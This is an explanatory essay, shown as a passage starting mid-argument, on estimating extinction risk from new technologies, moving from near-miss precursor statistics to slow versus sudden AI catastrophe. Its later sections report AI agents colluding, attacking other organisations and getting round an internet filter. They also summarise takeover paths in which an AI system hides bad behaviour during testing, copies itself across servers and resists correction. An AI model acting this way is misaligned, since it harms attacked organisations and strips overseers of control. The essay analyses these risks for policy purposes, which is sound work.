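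He starts from a Jeffreys prior, a standard way to express ignorance about an unknown probability. It has the same effect as having already seen half an extinction and half a survival, so the estimate before any evidence is 50 per cent. The forecaster then adds the real cases. With no extinctions among *n* inventions, the result is:

- estimate = (0 + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 1) = 1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*)

For ten categories this is 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent.

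Freitas-Groff also works out how high the risk could be without making the clean record very surprising. If each category has a chance *p* of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 1 per cent gives:

- upper bound = 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

For ten categories the bound is 37 per cent, the level of risk at which humanity would have had only a 1 in 100 chance of getting this far. Giving a figure that the true risk has a 99 per cent chance of being below requires a prior, which this bound does not use. With the Jeffreys prior, that figure is about 28 per cent.

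The 4.5 per cent is a reasonable estimate for someone who knows only that humanity has survived ten threatening kinds of invention. Freitas-Groff thinks it is probably too high, because it starts from 50 per cent and leaves out other evidence, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. *Estimating rate of occurrence of rare events with empirical bayes*, a paper on railway safety, describes the same difficulty. When an accident has never happened, the usual statistical method gives an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic, while a prior that expresses ignorance can be too cautious. The paper's remedy is to pool data from different hazards. This does not directly help with human extinction, because no hazard has ever caused it.

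The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as one invention. Freitas-Groff tried three ways of counting, here for extinction within ten years of an invention:

| What he counted | Number implied | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention separately | 91 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Categories of threatening invention | 10 | 4.5% | 37% |
| Inventions he thinks he would have found threatening at the time | 7.5 | 5.9% | 46% |

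All three rows describe the same history, yet the highest estimate is more than ten times the lowest. Freitas-Groff gives much less weight to inventions than to two other reference classes. The arrival of more capable species gives an average probability of 6.7 per cent for extinction within fifty years, and other proposed causes of human extinction give 0.005 per cent.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

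The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar problem, because accidents that damage a reactor's core are so rare that counting them reveals little about the risk. In 1978 a group of outside experts recommended that the NRC also study events that could have led to such an accident. The agency set up a programme to do so after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

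The programme looks for precursor events, which complete some but not all of the steps towards core damage. Analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that core damage would have followed each event. They count an event as a precursor if the chance is at least about 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 1985, for example, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the main supply of water to its steam generators, an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve failed to close properly. The operators restored the water supply, but NRC puts the chance of core damage at 1 in 100.

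Precursors can be used to estimate the rate of accidents in this way:

- accidents per year = precursors per year × average chance that a precursor becomes an accident

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives figures that allow a rough example. Between 1969 and 2005, analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions at American reactors, and 262 passed the threshold of 1 in a million:

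| Chance of core damage | Number of precursors | Minimum expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.300 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 | 0.021 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 | 0.014 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 96 | 0.001 |
| **Total** | **262** | **0.356** |

The last column multiplies the number of precursors by the lowest chance in each range. There were about seven precursors a year, with an average chance of at least 0.14 per cent each, which gives a minimum of about one core-damage accident a century across all American reactors. The period included one actual accident, at Three Mile Island.

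Three of the 262 events, including the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, account for 84 per cent of that minimum. Risk was also concentrated in the ten years to 2024, when two of the 74 precursors made up about 65 per cent of the total, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). On average, each of those two carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the others.

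Other industries use precursors too. In *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, Bier and Yi (1995) note that near-miss data can improve estimates when accidents are few. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) applies the idea to the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster. But engineers know how the parts of a reactor or an oil rig fit together and have records of how often many of them fail, whereas nobody has a comparable model of how a new technology might destroy humanity.

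### The same calculation for 24 technologies

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of general-purpose technologies has 24 entries, including nanotechnology, which was still mostly a prospect when they published it in 2005. Suppose that *k* of the 24 led to a precursor of extinction and that people survived every time. A Jeffreys prior for each of the two chances gives:

- chance that a technology leads to a precursor = (*k* + 0.5) ÷ 25
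- chance that a precursor ends in extinction = 0.5 ÷ (*k* + 1)

Multiplying them gives the estimate for a new technology:

| Precursors survived (*k*) | Chance of a precursor | Chance that it ends in extinction | Estimate for a new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 6% | 25% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 12.5% | 1.75% |
| 10 | 42% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| 24 | 98% | 2% | 1.96% |

The estimate stays below 2 per cent even if every technology on the list led to a precursor. Each survived precursor is evidence that precursors are common, which raises the estimate, but also that people can survive them, which lowers it. The two effects nearly cancel, so survived precursors alone can at most double the estimate.

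This limit depends on the prior. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks only 10 per cent of technologies lead to a precursor, and holds that view no more firmly than the Jeffreys prior implies. With no precursors, their estimate is 0.2 per cent. With three, it is 1.55 per cent, nearly eight times as high. Near misses should therefore raise the estimates of people who assumed that technologies rarely come close to disaster, but only to about what a more neutral forecaster's estimate already was.

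### How close each case came

The formula for the chance that a precursor ends in extinction uses only the number of survivals. A forecaster who knows more about the cases can estimate that chance directly. With three precursors, the chance that a technology leads to one stays at 14 per cent, and the results are:

| Chance that a precursor ends in extinction | Estimate for a new technology |
|---|---|
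| 0.1% | 0.014% |
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 7% |

The highest estimate is 500 times the lowest, but raising the number of precursors from none to 24 less than doubled the estimate. As with reactors, the estimate depends far more on how close each case came than on how many cases there were.

For extinction, the evidence on leaded petrol, CFCs and fossil fuels points towards an estimate as low as the top row of the table, or lower. Leaded petrol could not have killed everyone, the simulations of unchecked CFC use do not point to extinction, and Ord estimates the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000. Someone who examines these cases closely should therefore have a lower estimate of extinction risk than someone who knows only that there were three of them.

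The result is different for smaller catastrophes. The highest estimate of deaths from lead is less than a third below Steinhardt's threshold of 1 per cent of humanity in a decade, and one estimate of deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution exceeds it. A 10 or even 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that size is defensible, so the slow harms are better evidence about the risk of mass death than about the risk of extinction.

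### Products or technologies

Leaded petrol and CFCs are products rather than general-purpose technologies. The harm from leaded petrol can count against the combustion engine, but Lipsey's list has no entry for industrial chemistry, which produced CFCs. Adding industrial chemistry as a 25th technology lowers the estimate for three precursors only slightly, from 1.75 to 1.7 per cent. The list also leaves out nuclear weapons, which have a well-documented history of accidents and false alarms.

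Some of its entries overlap. The steam engine, the railway and the iron steamship are separate technologies on the list, as are the combustion engine, the motor vehicle and the aeroplane. Global warming could count against several of these, depending on how one attributes the emissions. Suppose leaded petrol and CFCs are two precursors, and warming adds none, one or three:

| Entries for warming | Estimate from survivals alone | Estimate if a precursor has a 10% chance of ending in extinction |
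|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.75% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The number of near misses counted hardly matters if the forecaster relies only on the number of survivals. It matters more if the forecaster also estimates how close each case came to catastrophe, because every extra near miss adds to the estimated risk. Entering the same warming three times would also exaggerate the evidence, since the entries are not independent.

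Counting products throughout gives a much smaller number. Three survived precursors among the 86,000 or so chemicals in the US government's inventory would imply a risk of about 1 in 200,000 for the next chemical. But a general-purpose technology can bring thousands of products into use. If it brought a thousand, each with the same risk, the total risk would be about 0.5 per cent.

A base rate can count either products or technologies, but it should use the same unit for the harmful cases and the total. Dividing three harmful products by 24 technologies overstates the danger of technology, unless each product stands for the technology behind it, and dividing three harmful technologies by 86,000 products understates it. The count by technology is better suited to a forecast about AI as a whole. A forecast about one AI program would need a count of products, preferably ones with a similar reach.

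### Harms with no path to extinction

Some people would not count leaded petrol as a precursor of extinction. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) defines a precursor as an event or group of events that must occur for an accident to happen. On that definition, leaded petrol can be a precursor only of a smaller catastrophe. The case for counting CFCs is stronger because they might have damaged harvests, though the steps from there to extinction are speculative.

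According to the National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), broader definitions of a precursor also include changes in an organisation's structure and culture, or large events outside it. The academy chose the narrow definition for its workshop to make it easier to discuss how an organisation looks for precursors without treating the organisation itself as one.

The case for counting leaded petrol is stronger if we compare it to a faulty safety system. The NRC's precursors include faults that did not even start an accident. In 2024 a backup generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania was out of order for 96 days. The plant did not need it during that time, but a power cut would have been more dangerous than usual, so the NRC counted the fault as a precursor. Eight of the ten precursors that year were faults of this kind.

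Leaded petrol exposed a similar fault in how governments dealt with new chemicals, since they let manufacturers spread a known poison for decades. They might also have failed to stop an equally widespread product that slowly did far worse damage.

This comparison has two problems. First, a much deadlier poison would have been easier to notice, so the failure with lead does not show that governments would have missed it. Second, the risk from a broken generator depends on how often the power fails, which engineers can estimate from records, but nobody knows how often industry comes close to introducing a product that could slowly destroy humanity. Leaded petrol is evidence of weak protection, but it does not provide a number for the calculation.

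### Choosing cases in hindsight

People who write about slow harms choose lead, CFCs and fossil fuels because they already know how much damage these did. The NRC avoids this selection bias by checking every report that plant operators have to file against the same criteria. In 2024 there were 165 such reports. An initial check excluded 141, and analysts found that nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. A tenth came from an inspection. Because the agency also counts the reports that weren't precursors, it can calculate how common precursors are.

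A forecaster could also ask the same questions about every entry on Lipsey's list. Many entries, such as writing and the waterwheel, would probably have no precursor, and these belong in the record as much as the harmful ones. This would also turn up cases that discussions of modern pollution overlook, such as the three-masted sailing ship, which carried smallpox, measles and other diseases to the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 56 million people there had died by the early 1600s, mostly from disease. That was around a tenth of humanity, a larger share than any of the industrial harms has killed.

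Knowing the outcome can also distort judgements of how close a case came to disaster. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a little-known historical event, and some were told how it ended. Those who knew the ending thought it had been more likely than the others did. People today know that humanity survived the CFC era, so they may underestimate the danger it was in. Someone searching for near misses to support an argument may overestimate it.

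### Survivorship and the anthropic shadow

The list of general-purpose technologies leaves out inventions that people abandoned as too dangerous, such as passenger airships. The technologies on it therefore have a better safety record than a sample of promising new technologies would. AI is already in wide use, but it may still prove to be a technology that people should have abandoned.

A more radical problem is that nobody can observe their own extinction, so observers always find a record without one, even if they survived by luck. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the evidence the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper on natural disasters.

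If each of 24 technologies had a 10 per cent chance of wiping out a planet's inhabitants, about 80 in 1,000 such planets would still be inhabited after all 24, compared with about 976 if the chance were 0.1 per cent. The inhabitants of every surviving planet would have the same record of no extinctions.

On one view, this record is no evidence of safety, because anyone able to look at it would have seen the same thing. The Jeffreys estimate would then stay at 50 per cent however many technologies people had survived. On the opposite view, survivors should conclude that they probably live on a planet of the safe kind, because surviving planets of that kind outnumber the others 12 to 1. The ordinary calculation gives the same result. This reasoning relies on the self-indication assumption, which holds that people should consider a possible world more likely if it contains more observers like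 them.

Turchin and his co-authors argue that the self-indication assumption limits the anthropic shadow but does not remove it. They also discuss a 2019 argument that the shadow does not affect estimates of natural extinction risk for humans, since earlier people could have observed the record too. They reply that people capable of understanding such risks have existed for only about fifty years. Philosophers have not settled the question, and the answer greatly affects the estimate. With three precursors, someone who thinks that survival is no evidence of safety would leave the chance that a precursor ends in extinction at 50 per cent, and their estimate for a new technology would be 7 per cent rather than 1.75.

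Lead poisoning and air pollution left many survivors who could record the deaths, so the anthropic shadow does not hide these slow harms, and their record is more reliable than the record of extinctions. This record is also indirect evidence about extinction. Disasters vary in size, so if technologies often had the power to kill everyone, they should also have killed a tenth or half of humanity fairly often. The epidemics that ships brought to the Americas are one of the few such cases.

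This evidence is weak for a danger that either kills everyone or does nothing, because a history of smaller disasters would give no warning of it. Turchin and his co-authors compare this kind of danger to an overinflated balloon, which holds its shape until someone pokes it with a pin.

### Near misses as false reassurance

People often treat a near miss as proof that they are safe. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to rate a fictional manager who had skipped an investigation into a possible design flaw before launching a spacecraft. The mission succeeded in one version of the story and failed in another. In a third, the spacecraft developed a fault, but the mission succeeded because the sun happened to be in the right position.

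The manager made the same decisions every time, yet people rated him almost as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and much lower after the failure. NASA had made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, and all seven astronauts died.

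In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, published in 2012, Tinsley and Dillon found that people respond to a near miss differently depending on how it is described. In situations such as deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, people took fewer precautions when they saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as one that almost happened.

The formula for the chance that a precursor ends in extinction has a similar weakness, because every survival lowers the result in the same way. That is reasonable if whatever saved people would probably work again. The treaty that ended CFC production is at least partly reassuring, since governments could negotiate another one. But if people escaped a worse ozone disaster because bromine was expensive and its compounds made poor refrigerants, that is no reason to expect them to survive the next dangerous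 chemical.

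## Whether AI harm is likely to be slow and diffuse or sudden

Leaded petrol, CFCs and carbon dioxide did their damage over decades, so they are a good model for AI only if its harms would also build up slowly. Some researchers expect many smaller harms that weaken society over years. Others worry more about a sudden disaster in which people lose control of an AI system before they understand what is happening.

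### Accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) named the two views "decisive" and "accumulative" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

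Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage, and with the build-up of nuclear weapons, in which each new weapon slightly raises the danger. But carbon dioxide does harm as it builds up, whereas a stock of warheads harms few people until someone fires one. Accumulative AI risk would combine the two, with damage along the way and a much greater danger at the end.

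To show how it might happen, she imagines the world in 2040:

- Fake images and AI-written propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs.
- Democracies and dictatorships alike watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.
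- The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.

In one scenario, years of fakes have destroyed people's trust in official information when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. The lack of trust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh does not say how likely this is. The harms in her scenario are meant to reinforce one another, which matters because a scenario with many parts can sound more probable than it is. Suppose collapse requires five conditions, each with an even chance of arising. If they are independent, all five occur only 3 per cent of the time. If each one that occurs raises the chance of the next to 80 per cent, the figure is 20 per cent. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on how strongly the harms reinforce one another, which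 nobody has measured. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to test models of these effects and work out which early warning signs to look for.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow path to catastrophe that needs no final collapse. The conference version has a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

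1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy.
2. These institutions also serve people because they need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
3. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, competition pushes companies and governments to use it, and they need people less.
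4. Institutions that no longer need people can drift away from what people want.
5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others. People with little economic power, for instance, find it harder to change the law.
6. The loss could become permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe even if many people were still alive.

No AI system has to rebel or malfunction for this to happen. Each one could do exactly what its owner asks.

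Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers, and many such governments are unaccountable. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less, though Norway still needed their work.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which AI takes over jobs until people cannot afford basic necessities. A government could address this by paying people an income, but Kulveit and colleagues' version is harder to prevent, because people who depend on that income may have little power to insist that it continue.

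### Christiano's two scenarios

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow failure, going out "with a whimper", and a sudden one, going out "with a bang", in *What failure looks like* (2019).

The slow failure begins because machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. A police force can use it to lower the number of reported crimes without reducing crime, and a company can use it to make customers feel satisfied without serving them better. As AI systems take over more decisions, society gets better at meeting its targets, but those targets match what people care about less and less. Economists made a similar mistake when they counted factory output as growth and left out the pollution.

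In the sudden failure, training accidentally produces AI systems that seek influence. They behave well for as long as good behaviour earns them more influence. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster disrupts normal life, and some of the systems stop cooperating. Others fail at the same time because developers trained them in similar ways. By then people rely on these systems too much to switch them off and start again. The sudden failure can therefore happen only after people have spent a long time handing over more and more control.

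### The case for a sudden catastrophe

Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes as an example of the conventional view, defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in total. This definition doesn't necessarily rule out a slow catastrophe. Ord counts climate change as an existential risk, although it builds up over centuries. The decisive event could be the moment when recovery becomes impossible, and such a moment may pass unnoticed during a slow process.

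The main argument that AI harm would be sudden is that a capable system with the wrong goal could behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system has more money and computing power and isn't switched off, so a system that understood this would have reason to wait. People would then see little sign of danger before the disaster.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, set out how people might lose control. The paper appeared in the journal *Science* and has 25 authors. It describes a path with these steps:

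- Developers train a system on a reward that only roughly captures what they want, or a criminal gives it a harmful goal on purpose.
- The system pursues the wrong goal, perhaps in a situation that its training did not cover.
- It gains people's trust, acquires money and copies itself to servers around the world, much as computer worms spread.
- It exploits flaws in the software that runs banks, supply chains and armed forces, and might use weapons.

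Each of these steps could happen quickly, because software works fast and can run as millions of copies. But Bengio and colleagues add that AI systems won't need to seize power if people hand it over. Companies and armies may have to let AI make decisions with little human checking to keep up with their rivals. This is close to gradual disempowerment, and David Krueger co-wrote both papers.

A sudden takeover is plausible only if an AI system can go from its first serious misbehaviour to overwhelming power before people react. Developers get a warning and a chance to fix the problem if weaker systems misbehave openly first, but they may get neither if the early systems that misbehave are also good at hiding it.

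### Objections to the gradual scenarios

Ben Garfinkel finds it hard to believe that AI accidents could be existential in gradual scenarios, because he expects people to fix most malfunctions. That is a good reason to doubt that a long series of malfunctions would end humanity, but a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems work as intended and most of the harm falls on people who don't control them.

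Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts, feedback only makes the danger worse. Jedlička argues that people resist in practice. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of power less likely.

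The writers' strike shows the strength and the limits of this objection. The writers won restrictions on AI because the studios still needed them. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, a strike would do the studios little harm. Resistance is therefore most effective early, while employers and governments still depend on people. Jedlička writes that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces equipped with AI could contain a later revolt.

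Jedlička warns that conflict over AI could itself be violent, and that humanity's past success in correcting its mistakes may partly reflect luck. He points out that some harms, including those of fossil fuels and combustion engines, become clear only once people depend on the technology. His objection is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but some of the alternatives he describes are more abrupt.

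### How a slow build-up can end in a sudden collapse

Suppose ten power lines share a city's electricity equally, and each can carry up to 100 units. When one fails, the other nine take over its load:

- At 80 units per line, a failure raises the others to about 89, and the lights stay on.
- At 91 units per line, the same failure raises the others to just over 101. All nine overload, and the city goes dark.

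Demand may have crept up for years without any visible effect. Once it passed 90 units, the system no longer had enough spare capacity to survive the loss of a single line.

In the simulation of unchecked CFC use, ozone low in the tropical stratosphere collapsed in a similar way after decades of steadily rising emissions.

A society's spare capacity includes staff who can work without software, news that people believe, and governments that can cooperate in an emergency. AI could erode all of these while daily life seemed normal, or even improved. Kasirzadeh describes how a small disturbance could then spread from one weakened system to another, each failure making the next more likely. The final weeks of such a collapse might seem as sudden as an AI takeover to the people living through them.

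For the collapse to be existential, people must also be unable to recover. In August 2003 a software fault kept operators in Ohio from noticing that power lines were failing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Most had it back within days, because engineers still knew how to restart the grid. Kasirzadeh accepts that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but argues that today's world is far more interconnected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but most economies were growing again within a year or two, so it is poor evidence that recovery would fail.

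The accumulative hypothesis is most convincing when the slow harm also destroys the means of recovery, such as the skills people would need to manage without AI. Even then, some regions would probably be less badly hit and could help the others rebuild.

### Sudden incidents in 2026

AI systems did sudden harm in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. From 11 to 13 July, agents from the test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause on 20 July, according to its August technical report on the incident.

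METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

This was a precursor event in the sense nuclear regulators use. The agents pursued a goal nobody had set and broke into another organisation's computers, completing several steps on the path Bengio and colleagues describe, but no permanent loss of control followed. Without a reliable model of the remaining steps, nobody can calculate how close the incident came to something worse. OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to trace it, which shows that AI agents can attack faster than their developer can trace the attack.

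Other incidents took longer to come to light. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. These delays of weeks or months were far shorter than the decades it took to recognise the harm from lead or CFCs, but a few months could be too long if an AI system were trying to spread.

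### Diffuse effects on jobs and skills

The best-known evidence of diffuse harm concerns young workers. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The first version of their study, a year earlier, put the relative decline at 13 per cent.

The cause is in dispute. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic cut back at about the same time, so young programmers would have struggled to find work even without AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors try to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm, but a firm may cut some jobs more than others for reasons unrelated to AI. They also say in the title of the new version that there is "No Widespread Displacement". The gap is far from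 the loss of 40 per cent of jobs in Kasirzadeh's scenario, though it is the kind of early sign one would expect before such a loss.

Experiments provide clearer evidence that AI can weaken skills. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish secondary-school pupils access to an AI chatbot while they practised mathematics. These pupils scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than pupils without it. In a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

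Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among 52 software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who used AI scored 50 per cent on a test of what they had learned, while the others scored 67 per cent. Both experiments assigned people to groups at random, so they are stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. But they measured short-term learning and do not show that a whole profession would lose its skills. The success of the hint-giving chatbot suggests that better design can prevent some of the damage.

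The evidence supports the slow view's claim that small harms are spreading through society, but not yet its claim that they combine and grow into a danger to civilization.

### What the pauses show about correction

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work after the summer's incidents. According to Axios, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted hacking tests by outsiders and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

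These measures did not solve the problem. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then announced a wider pause in the training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools.

The companies' response within weeks is encouraging, but a pause after a dramatic failure is weak evidence that a company would also stop for a slow harm. OpenAI and Anthropic acted because their agents had broken into computers or escaped restrictions, and neither paused training because of AI's effects on jobs or skills. The makers of leaded petrol also reacted quickly to a visible accident when they suspended sales in 1925, but they later resumed sales, and exhaust continued to poison the public.

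### AI compared with lead, CFCs and carbon dioxide

The table separates two kinds of AI harm because they differ from each other as much as they do from pollution. The entries for AI are judgements based on limited evidence.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | Dependence on AI | AI agents out of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm accumulate? | Yes, in bone and soil | Yes, in the air | Yes, for centuries | Probably, as skills disappear | Not necessarily |
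| How long until it shows? | Decades for the public | About 50 years | Over a century | Probably years | Days to months so far |
| Who bears it? | The public, especially children | Everyone | Everyone, especially poor and future people | Workers, pupils and citizens | Victims of attacks, possibly everyone |
| Can people measure it? | Yes, in blood and bone | Yes | Yes | Partly, by testing people without AI | Partly, from records of what agents do |
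| Do substitutes exist? | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | Partly, such as tools that teach | Partly, such as less independent systems |
| Does the cause adapt to countermeasures? | No | No | No | Not by itself | Yes, it can |

Pollutants are a reasonable model for dependence on AI, which may build up unnoticed and affect people who had little say in it. They are a poor model for AI agents, mainly because agents can adapt, whereas chlorine kept reacting with ozone in the same way after scientists began to measure it. An agent that meets an internet filter may look for a way around it, as happened in September. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems might also behave well only while someone is testing them, in which case a good test result would be weak evidence of what they would do afterwards.

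The companies that made pollutants did adapt, for example by disputing the evidence or replacing a banned chemical with a similar one. AI companies could do the same. With AI agents, regulators may have to deal with both a company and a product that can work around their rules.

### AI as PFAS, asbestos or plastic

Several writers compare AI with materials that spread before people understood the harm. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that some AI harms resemble a low dose of PFAS, which raises the risk for many people, though the victims can't be identified. For example, a hiring program that ranks certain applicants slightly lower every time is much harder to detect than one that rejects someone outright.

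Suppose such a program cuts an applicant's chance of an interview from 10 to 9 per cent. Someone who applies for 50 jobs can expect 4.5 interviews instead of 5 and will not notice the difference. A million such applicants would lose half a million interviews between them.

The essay also draws a lesson from American chemical regulation, where agencies in the 1970s reached very different estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. In 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended separating estimates of how large a risk is from decisions about how much risk to accept. AI developers can easily blur the two, since a company that chooses the test for its own model may also be choosing the result. Robert Kehoe had a similar influence when he defined lead poisoning by its visible symptoms.

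According to the same essay, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has compared AI with asbestos because both are useful, and people build them invisibly into everything and then struggle to remove them. The comparison fits AI inside other software well. But a company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, while asbestos stays in a wall until someone removes it.

Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* begins with celluloid, which replaced scarce ivory in billiard balls in the 1860s. By 1972 scientists had found plastic debris in the Sargasso Sea, and plastic is now hard to avoid. The article argues that AI is spreading in the same way, with almost 65 per cent of Americans not recognising when they are using it. Consumers cannot reject a product they do not know they are using, so the article recommends rules based on the risk of each use,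 as in the European Union's AI Act.

These comparisons are useful for hiring software, education and other everyday uses of AI. But writers chose them in hindsight, so they cannot show that AI will be harmful too. The essay on PFAS points out that every analogy for AI is also an argument about who should control it. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons suggests arms control, comparing it with electricity suggests investment, and comparing it with a pollutant suggests that there will be time for long studies and gradual regulation.

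Bengio and colleagues write that people took decades to acknowledge climate change and act on it, and that for AI "decades could be too long". This applies to slow harms as well as sudden ones. The studies that linked lead to lower intelligence followed children for years, but lead did not change in that time. A ten-year study of an AI tutor would describe a product that had long since changed, and the product's successors might already be in most schools.

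### What each view recommends

Diffuse harms from AI are more likely than a sudden catastrophe, since some of them have probably begun. An existential catastrophe is easier to explain as a sudden event than as a slow decline that people never correct, though a slow decline could create the conditions for a sudden event. Precautions should reflect how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

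For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of organisations that each monitor one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for a banking crisis. Kulveit and colleagues would track how much influence people still have, for example through the share of national income that goes to workers, and limit AI's influence where necessary. Governments could tax AI more heavily, or require that people, not AI, make certain decisions.

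Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, is harder to apply to diffuse harms. Hugging Face can identify who attacked it, but a graduate who cannot find work cannot prove that AI is the reason. The essay on PFAS suggests borrowing from cases about toxic chemicals, where courts have had to decide who must prove the cause of an illness. A tax or a compensation fund would avoid the need for proof in each case, but it would charge some companies for harm they did not do.

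For sudden risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control, similar to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when an AI system reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a company could commit in advance not to release a model that can break into well-defended computer networks until it has shown that its safeguards work. They also want governments to be ready to halt development, restrict what AI systems may do on their own and require security strong enough to keep out foreign spies. Developers would have to show that a system is safe, which reverses the Kehoe rule. Bengio and colleagues also support holding developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented.

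Thresholds of this kind would do little about harm from millions of ordinary uses of an AI system that never becomes dangerously capable, and monitoring would do little about an attack that is over in three days. Governments can combine the two, as Kasirzadeh proposes. If money or political attention is short, the most dangerous systems should come first, because a mistake with them may be impossible to correct.

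However, researchers need to start some monitoring now, because the lack of a baseline hid the harm from lead. Schools and hospitals can still test people who learned their skills without AI, but in twenty years there may be few of them left.
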